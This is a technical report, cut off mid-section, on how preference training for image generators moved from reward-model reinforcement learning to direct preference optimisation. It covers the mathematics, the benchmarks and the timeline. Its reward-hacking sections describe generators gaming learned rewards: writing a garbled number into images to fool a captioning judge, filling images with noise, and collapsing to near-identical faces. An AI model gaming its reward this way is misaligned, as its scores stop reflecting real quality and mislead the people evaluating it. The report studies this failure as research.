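# The shift from reinforcement learning from human feedback to direct preference optimisation in generative models

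## Generators, human preferences and two ways of training on them

Developers first pretrain a generative model for images, video, sound or 3D objects on a very large collection of captioned examples, until it can produce new ones. They then adjust the model to produce outputs that people prefer, a step known as preference training or alignment. Two methods have dominated that step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate neural network, the reward model, to predict human judgements. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries outputs and is adjusted according to their scores, to move the generator towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the generator itself on pairs of better and worse outputs, using a loss much like an ordinary classifier's and no reinforcement learning.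 Both methods came to image generation from language models. DPO spread quickly from late 2023, and reinforcement learning has returned since 2025.

### How a generator makes a picture

Take the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door". A diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers, which on a screen would look like static, and removes a little of the noise at each step until a picture remains. It learns this from the reverse exercise. The training program takes a captioned photograph, mixes in a known amount of random noise, and has the network predict the noise. With $x_0$ for the clean image, $\epsilon$ for the noise, $t$ for the noise level and $c$ for the prompt, the loss is

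$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2,$$

the average squared error of the network's guess $\epsilon_\theta$ when it sees the noisy image $x_t$. In the standard version each removal step also includes a small random draw, so two runs from the same starting noise can end in different bicycles.

A flow-matching model replaces the noise schedule with a straight line between image and noise, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the velocity along that line, $\epsilon - x_0$. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted velocity back to $t = 0$. It normally makes no further random draws, so the starting noise determines the image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats diffusion and flow matching as views of one process, in which a learned velocity field carries noise to data.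 A training method devised for one can therefore usually be adapted to the other.

Autoregressive image models work more like language models. They represent a picture as a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary, and generate them one at a time, each conditional on the prompt and the previous tokens. A decoder then turns the sequence into pixels. One example is T2I-R1, which *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates from the diffusion methods it surveys. DPO needs the probability of a whole picture, which an autoregressive model gives directly as the product of its token probabilities. For a diffusion model, this probability takes a lot of computation because many different denoising paths could have produced the same picture, so the diffusion version of DPO has to approximate it.

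### What pretraining leaves out

The pretraining loss measures how accurately the network recovers noise or velocity, not whether people would like the resulting image. A kink in a bicycle's front wheel may add almost nothing to the squared error over the whole image, although a viewer would spot it at once. The loss also favours imitating any dull or badly lit photographs in the training data. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists compositional harmony, texture, faithfulness to the prompt and coherence of style among the qualities that this training does not directly capture.

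The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training with much the same loss on a small set of chosen images. Meituan's *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using hundreds of thousands of expert-checked images at this stage, compared with 1.2 billion samples in the full corpus for its image generator. Such a set improves light, composition and texture in general. But the generator still learns only by imitating good examples, without any images labelled as bad, and in particular none of its own.

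### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair supplies the missing contrast. It consists of two outputs for the same prompt, and a label that marks one as the winner and the other as the loser. The label usually comes from a person, though another model can provide it. To turn such choices into something a network can learn, both RLHF and DPO commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every output a score $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

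$$P(x_w \text{ beats } x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Suppose one bicycle picture scores 2 and another scores 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 are predicted to choose the first. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same prediction. A gap of 3 raises it to 95 in 100, and equal scores give an even split. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is $-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)$, where $s_w$ is the score of the chosen picture and $s_l$ is the score of the other. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first picture and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a wrong prediction changes the network more than a right one.

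The model simplifies preferences by giving each picture one score, so it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), this pattern arises naturally when many people give feedback. A forecast of 73% also does not distinguish a public split between two firm opinions from one in which everybody is undecided. Finally, a comparison between two pictures does not record how good either one is. Xu and colleagues obtained weaker images from a reward model trained on pairs than from one trained on marks out of five, and they attribute the difference to this omission.

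### The objective that both methods share

If a generator simply chased the highest score, it could drift towards strange images that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(c,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the generator being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before preference training began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over outputs drawn from $\pi_\theta$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability $\pi_\theta$ assigns to an output and the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ assigns to it. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the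 same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart.

The number beta sets how strongly training penalises that distance. If the reference model paints the door in sunshine half the time and in shade the other half, and the reward is 1 for sunshine and 0 for shade, the best compromise with beta at 1 is sunshine in 73% of pictures. With beta at 0.1 the share rises to more than 99.99%, and with beta at 10 it is 52%. According to Lai and colleagues, a small beta reduces diversity and encourages reward hacking, meaning a higher score without better pictures, while a large beta limits what training can gain.

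RLHF approaches this objective in two steps. Developers first fit the reward model to the preference pairs. They then have the generator produce images, score them with the reward model, and adjust the generator based on the scores. Some systems leave out the penalty. DPO rearranges the same formula so that the generator's probabilities, compared with the reference model's, serve as the reward. Developers can then apply the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the generator.

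### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a fixed set of outputs collected beforehand. Online training keeps generating new outputs from the current model and needs a judge to assess them as they appear. Standard DPO is offline. The main reinforcement learning algorithms are online, including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rewards each of several outputs for one prompt relative to the group's average. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites as an advantage of DPO that it does not depend on how the samples were generated, so they can come from another model.

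Both DPO and RLHF can be done offline or online. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes online DPO, in which a person or a reward model labels fresh pairs during training, which takes more computing and annotation. Reward-weighted fine-tuning can work offline by applying a reward model to a fixed set of generated images. Many DPO projects also use reward models. For example, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of filling in missing parts of images, uses them to score the candidates for its DPO pairs.

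*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that online preference learning often produces better results than offline learning. When an online reinforcement learning run beats an offline DPO run, the fresh samples may therefore be the reason. An experiment that changes both the training method and the use of fresh samples cannot separate their effects.

### The measuring instruments

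Six measures recur in the evidence on both methods. The annotation counts below are those that Liu and colleagues compiled.

| Measure | What produces the number |
|---|---|
| PickScore | A network that learned from 584,747 choices by 6,394 users of a web application. It builds on CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text |
| HPSv2 | Another CLIP-based network, which learned from 798,090 choices by 57 paid annotators |
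| ImageReward | A network built on BLIP, a different image-and-text model, which learned from 136,892 comparisons by an annotation company's staff |
| GenEval | An object detector that checks whether the requested objects appear, in the right number, colour and position |
| VBench | A set of automatic tests for video, covering aspects such as smooth motion and a subject that keeps its appearance |
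| Arena Elo | A rating that rises and falls as people vote between two models' outputs for the same prompt |

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are themselves reward models, and their agreement with people is modest. Liu and colleagues collected figures for how often each one gives the higher score to the image people preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. HPSv2 scores 83% on the dataset built for it, but between 59% and 67% on four others. PickScore reaches 70.5% on its own dataset and ImageReward 65.1%.

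Developers use the same networks as rewards in training, and a score is weak evidence of quality when the model was trained to raise it. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro to raise its HPSv2 score. That score and a separate aesthetic score rose, but measures of composition and of match with the prompt fell. When they trained on an object detector's score instead, the preference and aesthetic scores fell. They also assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had visible defects and one that did not. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%. A rise in the trained score shows that the optimisation worked, but showing that the pictures improved requires other measures or human votes.

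*DynEval* (2026) traces some of GenEval's errors to the detector it depends on. In *EPIC* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked as failures and judged 190 of them correct. The same paper treats GenEval as largely saturated, so small differences between high scores mean little.

Arena ratings come closest to measuring human preference directly, because people cast the votes. They follow the Bradley-Terry curve on another scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised the rating of Qwen-Image-2.0, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, by 78 points to 1193. On the usual scale, that corresponds to winning about 61% of votes against its earlier version. But training and testing are becoming less separate here too, as arena votes are also used to train reward models. *Post-Training Frontier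 Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one trained on around 5 million arena votes covering more than 100 image models.

### Two senses of "RLHF"

Laboratories do not use the term RLHF consistently. In the narrow sense, it means learning a reward model from human judgements and then optimising the generator against it. Xu and colleagues use it this way for a pipeline of reward models and GRPO. In the broad sense, it covers any training on preferences. The "RLHF" section of the LongCat-Image report lists DPO as one of three strategies, alongside GRPO and the team's own online method. Ma and colleagues use both senses. They contrast "reward-based RLHF" with "reward-free DPO" in their text, but their table of image methods lists Diffusion-DPO, the adaptation of DPO to diffusion models, under both headings.

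DPO is a form of RLHF in the broad sense of the term, so the claim that DPO replaced RLHF makes sense only in the narrow sense. The rest of this report uses "RLHF" in the narrow sense.

### From 2023 to 2026

- **2023.** Two methods, DDPO and DPOK, apply reinforcement learning to the denoising steps of diffusion models. DPO appears for language models, and late in the year Diffusion-DPO carries it over to image generators.
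- **2024.** Stability AI applies Diffusion-DPO to the large base models of Stable Diffusion 3. Researchers extend DPO to audio with Tango 2 and to video with VideoDPO.
- **2025.** Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO bring group-based online reinforcement learning to flow-matching models. In December Meituan's team describes LongCat-Image, which goes through DPO first and a smaller amount of online training afterwards.
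- **2026.** In May both the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describe tuning with reward models and variants of GRPO. The fuller account of Qwen-Image-2.0-RL follows in June, and its pipeline contains no DPO stage.

Based on these dates alone, DPO could be the successor to RLHF, a cheaper first stage before it, or a temporary measure while developers worked out how to run reinforcement learning on large generators. The answer may differ for images, video, sound and 3D objects, and it depends on what each method requires, what it costs and which methods released systems use.

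## Training with a reward model and reinforcement learning

The original RLHF procedure needs people only at the start, to supply the judgements used to train the reward model. The generator then produces images for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring images more likely. The updated generator produces the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

### From judgements to a reward model

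In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe how they collected human preferences. They took 10,000 prompts written by real users, each with four to nine generated images. Annotators rated every image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 preference pairs, compared with one from a two-way choice. After two months the team had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts.

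They fitted the network to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It overfitted quickly, so they froze 70% of the pretrained network's transformer layers. The finished model agreed with human choices 65.1% of the time, close to the 65.3% rate at which two annotators agreed with each other on a separate set of 778 pairs. Two researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. A generator trained on such a score therefore follows a rough average of the preferences of people who often disagree. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised the model's accuracy by only two percentage points.

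### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning for language models uses the probability of a whole output, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. Xu, Liu and colleagues concluded in April 2023 that the usual RLHF approach would not work for diffusion models. A month later, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which avoids the problem by using the probability of each denoising step instead of the probability of the whole picture.

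Reinforcement learning describes a system that is in some state, chooses an action according to a policy, and collects rewards. DDPO fits image generation into that scheme as follows:

- **State:** the prompt $c$, the noise level $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$.
- **Action:** the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ that the sampler draws next.
- **Policy:** the generator itself, written $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$.
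- **Reward:** the score $r(x_0,c)$ after the last step, and zero after every earlier one.

Each step is a draw from a normal distribution with a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$, centred on the network's prediction $\mu_\theta$. Its log-probability is therefore exact and easy to compute: apart from a constant, it equals $-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$. The policy gradient then gives the direction in which to change the generator's parameters:

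$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, and the expectation covers denoising runs from the current generator. Each term changes the probability of a step the sampler took, in proportion to the score of the finished image. Suppose the network predicts a value of 0.50 for one spot on the bicycle's wheel, and the random draw changes it to 0.53. The update moves the prediction towards 0.53 if the image scores well and away from it if the image scores badly. Most such draws do not affect the score, so the useful signal appears only in the average over many images.

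Judging whether a picture scored well or badly requires a point of comparison. Black and colleagues subtract the running average score for the same prompt from each picture's score, then divide by the standard deviation. If pictures of a wolf average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a picture that scores 6.5 counts as +1 and one that scores 5.5 counts as −1. This relative score is called the advantage, $A$.

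The formula does not use the gradient of the reward, so any program that returns a number can supply the reward. However, the formula needs random draws during sampling, which flow-matching models normally do not make. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO addressed this problem in 2025.

The obvious alternative to DDPO was reward-weighted regression, which keeps the ordinary denoising loss but gives high-scoring images more weight. Black and colleagues compared the two on three rewards, and DDPO did better on all of them. Collecting fresh images more often improved the weighted method up to a point, but it still did worse than DDPO, so fresh samples alone do not explain DDPO's lead.

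### Reusing images and limiting each update

The policy gradient is correct only for images from the current generator. After a single update the batch is out of date, although producing it took most of the work. Importance sampling makes further use of it. The method multiplies each term by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)},$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ stands for the parameters that produced the images. If a step has become 10% more probable under the updated generator, it counts 1.1 times. In this way Black and colleagues obtained four updates from each batch of 256 images.

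The correction becomes unreliable as the two versions drift apart. DDPO therefore borrows clipping from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

The objective stops rising once $\rho_t$ passes $1+\varepsilon$ for a picture with a positive advantage, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ for one with a negative advantage. Beyond those limits the gradient is zero, so the step has no further influence on the update. Black and colleagues had to set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, which is very small compared with the values used in other reinforcement learning tasks.

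### The KL term in DPOK

Clipping limits the distance from the previous round's generator, but many small moves can still add up to a large one. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, use much the same policy gradient and add the KL penalty from the shared objective, which measures the distance from the pretrained model. The exact penalty would again need the probability of a whole picture. They replace it with an upper bound, a sum over the denoising steps:

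$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0|c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_0|c)\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\big)\Big].$$

Both models draw each step from a normal distribution with the same variance, so every term on the right reduces to the squared distance between their predictions, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. Running the pretrained network alongside the new one during training gives this value at each step.

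Fan and colleagues tested the penalty on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Training without it produced some rabbits with oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes, while training with it produced images with both a high reward and a high score on a separate aesthetic measure.

Researchers still disagreed about whether the KL penalty was necessary. Black and colleagues trained on DPOK's four test prompts with the same reward but no penalty, and reported higher scores than DPOK. However, they also used different training settings and trained one model on all four prompts, whereas DPOK used a separate model for each, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. On "four wolves in the park", their aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 images. As a safeguard, they inspected saved versions of the model by eye and kept the last one before the pictures deteriorated.

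### Sending the reward's gradient through the sampler

DDPO uses only the score that the reward model returns. But ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are neural networks, so a backward pass through one of them also gives the score's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would alter the score. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) divides reward-based methods by whether they use this gradient. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp propagate it back from the image through the sampler to the generator's parameters. These three methods count as RLHF in the narrow sense but need no policy gradient.

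ReFL, which Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, sends the reward gradient through a single denoising step. They had noticed that final pictures predicted from partly denoised images score uniformly low during the first 15 of 40 steps, but that after step 30 the scores separate good pictures from bad ones. ReFL therefore runs the sampler to a random point in the last ten steps, predicts the finished picture directly from there, and updates the generator through that prediction. It mixes in ordinary pretraining updates to slow overfitting.

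*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which runs the sampler to the end, scores the actual final image and can send the gradient back through all 50 steps. This takes a lot of memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer at every step. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which presents AlignProp, puts the requirement at about 20 GB for ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one image and about 1 TB for backpropagation through the full sampling chain.

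Both teams reduced memory use in the same two ways. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction, so that a layer computes $Wx + BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. This cut AlignProp's trainable parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and halved its memory use to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing stores only a few intermediate results and recomputes the others when the backward pass needs them. This reduced AlignProp's memory use further, to 15 GB, which fits on a single GPU, but it roughly doubled the computation per training step.

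Truncation sends the gradient through only the last $K$ steps, which saves more computation and prevents failures. Clark and colleagues found that gradients exploded as $K$ grew. When Prabhudesai and colleagues sent the gradient through the full chain, within two epochs the generator produced the same image for every prompt.

The teams disagree about the best $K$. Clark and colleagues reached an HPSv2 score of 0.347 with one step, 0.350 with five and 0.303 with all 50. Prabhudesai and colleagues drew $K$ at random between 0 and 50 for each update and scored 3.30, apparently on a scale ten times larger, against 2.91 with one step. Xu, Liu and colleagues had found training through the last step alone very unstable. The three teams used different prompts and training schedules, which may explain the disagreement.

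All these methods need a differentiable reward. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that a human preference is not differentiable but a network that stands in for it is. Some other rewards are not differentiable either, such as file size measured by a standard program. Developers can sometimes work around this. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable form, and a later method, LaSRO, trains a differentiable substitute for the reward.

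### What the early experiments achieved

All five methods started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. The DDPO experiments were the most varied. To train for file size, Black and colleagues used the names of 398 animals as prompts and rewarded either small or large JPEG files. To train for beauty, they used the names of 45 common animals and the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small model trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. The only other DDPO experiment with a reward learned from human judgements was the comparison with DPOK, which used ImageReward.

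For prompt matching, the researchers had LLaVA, a model that takes in images and text, describe each picture, and they rewarded the generator when the description was close to the prompt. The prompts described the 45 animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The original generator never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have produced no reward to learn from. Its results on that prompt improved because training on the other prompts carried over. The generator also improved on activities outside the training set, such as taking an exam, although nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons or artwork.

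| Method | Reward and training prompts | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Aesthetic score, 45 animals | 7.4 after 50,000 scored images | Clark and colleagues |
| DPOK | ImageReward, 183 test prompts | Reward rose from 0.13 to 0.58, aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.35 | Fan and colleagues |
| ReFL | ImageReward, real users' prompts | Won 58.8% of human comparisons with the original model | Xu, Liu and colleagues |
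| DRaFT-LV | HPSv2, its own training prompts | Reward rose from 0.270 to 0.354 | Clark and colleagues |
| AlignProp | HPSv2, 2,400 prompts | People preferred it to the original model in 79.2% of comparisons for quality and 65.6% for prompt match | Prabhudesai and colleagues |

The DDPO figure comes from a rerun its developers did because a bug had affected the first aesthetic results. DRaFT-LV, a variant of DRaFT, adds noise back to each finished image to make several noisy copies, then sums the last-step gradient over them. It learned about twice as fast as single-step DRaFT.

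The DDPO and DRaFT rows show only the reward used in training, so the human comparisons are stronger evidence. Fan and colleagues also asked eight raters to compare DPOK with supervised fine-tuning, each using 20,000 images. The raters preferred DPOK for both prompt match and image quality.

Using the reward's gradient was much faster. Clark and colleagues reported that DRaFT maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. On HPSv2, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO needed about 23 hours on the same four GPUs. However, the original model already scored 2.74 on the training prompts, so the gain was small. In a more informative comparison, people preferred AlignProp's pictures to DDPO's 82.4% of the time for quality and 63.6% for prompt match.

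### Reward hacking

Reward hacking raises the score without improving the output, and sometimes makes the output worse. One of the first cases in image generation came from DDPO, when Black and colleagues asked for a given number of animals and again used LLaVA as the judge. The generator learned to write the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals, because LLaVA treated the written number as evidence of the count. One picture showed eight turtles beneath the garbled caption "sixx ttutttas". When the reward favoured larger files, training eventually filled the images with noise.

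Loss of variety is a less obvious form. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) applied DDPO to a generator of celebrity faces and compared 1,000 images from before and after. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the new faces clustered around the highest-scoring face from the original model. Each picture may look fine on its own, so the loss doesn't show in the score or in a few samples.

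Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore, which they had not trained on, to check whether the gains carried over. Shrinking the LoRA correction after training was a better remedy than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. To restore variety, they randomly disabled up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor during training, but the generator still produced near-identical images.

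### Which burdens belong to reinforcement learning

By late 2023 developers had several reasons to look for a simpler method. One was that online reinforcement learning inherently needs fresh samples. In DDPO, a batch of 256 images at 50 steps each took 12,800 denoising steps and supported four updates. Importance sampling lets each batch be reused for a few updates, and a shorter sampler would reduce the number of denoising steps, but the generator still has to keep producing images throughout training.

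The number of networks in memory depends on the algorithm. Any RLHF run needs a reward model, which can be large. When LLaVA served as the reward model, it occupied a separate machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. DPOK also needed the pretrained model for its KL penalty and a value network to predict the final score from a half-finished picture, while DDPO used neither. With LoRA, switching off the added weights recovers the pretrained model, so a KL penalty does not require a second full copy.

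Policy gradients have high variance because they are estimated from the scores of random samples. The amount of variance depends on the algorithm. DPOK subtracts a value network's prediction from the reward, which raised the final ImageReward score on the prompt "A dog on the moon" from 0.86 to 1.51. Ma and colleagues explain that GRPO uses the average score of a group of samples instead of a value network.

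The 2023 algorithms gave one reward to a long chain of steps, which was partly a design choice. In DDPO, all 50 steps receive the same reward for a picture, even if only a few of them bent the bicycle's wheel. Reinforcement learning also allows rewards at intermediate steps, but people judge finished pictures, and ImageReward's scores carried little information early in denoising. Ma and colleagues still list instability under sparse rewards among the main bottlenecks in 2026.

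Any method that optimises hard against a learned reward is vulnerable if the reward can be exploited. DRaFT and AlignProp, which do not use a policy gradient, both collapsed to near-identical images, so a better reinforcement learning algorithm would not have removed this vulnerability.

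## How direct preference optimisation works, for text and for diffusion models

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that developers can train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The objective behind RLHF has an exact solution that links each reward function to one best generator, so developers can fit the generator directly to the recorded choices. The derivation applies to any generator that assigns probabilities to its outputs, but diffusion models need several further approximations.

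### The best generator for a given reward

The shared objective rewards high scores and penalises distance from the reference model. For a single prompt $c$, with the KL divergence written out as an average, it is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[r(c,x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

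$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\,\exp\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution, but its values need not add up to one. Dividing it by its own total, $Z(c)=\sum_x \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\exp(r(c,x)/\beta)$, fixes that and gives

$$\pi^*(x|c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\,\exp\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big).$$

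The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(c)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best generator is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled.

The formula can be applied to the painted door from the first section. The reference model paints sunshine and shade half the time each, the rewards are 1 for sunshine and 0 for shade, and beta is 1. Sunshine gets the weight $0.5\times e=1.359$ and shade keeps $0.5$. The total $Z$ is 1.859, so sunshine's share is 73%, as before. Under this formula, no finite reward can raise the probability of an output that the reference model gives zero probability, which limits the whole approach.

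Developers cannot compute $\pi^*$ directly and generate from it, because $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible output for the prompt. That sum is easy with two kinds of door, but there are too many possible pictures or paragraphs to add up.

### Rewriting the reward

Rafailov and colleagues solved the same equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)}+\beta\log Z(c).$$

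For the sunny door, the first term is $\log(0.731/0.5)=0.380$ and the second is $\log 1.859=0.620$, which add up to the reward of 1. For the shaded door, they are $-0.620$ and $0.620$, which add up to 0.

The troublesome $Z(c)$ is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(c)$, so it cancels:

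$$P(x_w \text{ beats } x_l\mid c)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x_w|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w|c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x_l|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l|c)}\right).$$

In the example with the two doors, $0.380-(-0.620)$ equals the reward gap of 1, with no need for $Z$. $Z$ also cancels for rankings of several outputs under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists.

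Any generator now defines a reward of its own, the implicit reward

$$\hat r_\theta(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)}.$$

The implicit reward is positive for outputs that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. Rafailov and colleagues proved that it can represent the same preferences as any reward a separate network could express, provided that beta is positive and the reference model gives every output some probability. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best generator. Rewards that differ only in this way form a family, and each family contains exactly one member that can be written as an implicit reward.

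### The loss and its gradient

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the generator in training and applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss to the recorded pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(c,x_w,x_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w|c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l|c)}\right)\right].$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. For text, every term is easy to obtain because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which the model computes anyway (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Each pair needs four such sums, one for each response under each model. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 and batches of 64 pairs by default, but a beta of 0.5 for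 summarising forum posts.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has raised the winner's log-probability by 2 and lowered the loser's by 1. The winner is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the loser about 0.37 times as probable, so the odds of the winner against the loser have grown about twentyfold. The margin between their implicit rewards is $0.1\times(2-(-1))=0.3$. The predicted chance that a person picks the winner is therefore only $\sigma(0.3)=0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574$, or about 0.554. When beta is small, fitting even a modest preference takes a large change in probabilities.

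The gradient shows what the next update does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(c,x_l)-\hat r_\theta(c,x_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_w|c)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_l|c)\big)\Big].$$

The last bracket gives the direction, which makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable. The sigmoid in front weights each pair, and beta multiplies that weight. In the example, the sigmoid is $\sigma(-0.3)=0.426$. The weight is larger for pairs that the generator still orders wrongly and small for those it already separates well.

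| Margin between winner and loser | Predicted preference for the winner | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −0.3 | 0.426 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Training starts in the middle row, because the generator begins as a copy of the reference model and every log-ratio is zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that without the weight, raising the probability of winners and lowering that of losers could make a language model degenerate.

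The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of $-1$ for the winner and $-4$ for the loser also produce a margin of 0.3, although both outputs have become less probable.

For text, developers first have the reference model write two responses to each prompt and ask people which is better. They then minimise the loss on the stored pairs. If they use a public dataset instead, the reference should ideally be the model that produced its responses. When that model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a language model on the winning responses to get a reference closer to the data.

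The second stage requires no new samples and avoids the variance problem of policy gradients. Rafailov and colleagues trace part of that problem to the term $\beta\log Z(c)$. Developers using reinforcement learning have to estimate a similar quantity as the baseline for judging scores, but in DPO the term has already cancelled.

### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution. Four conditions have to hold before they reach it in practice.

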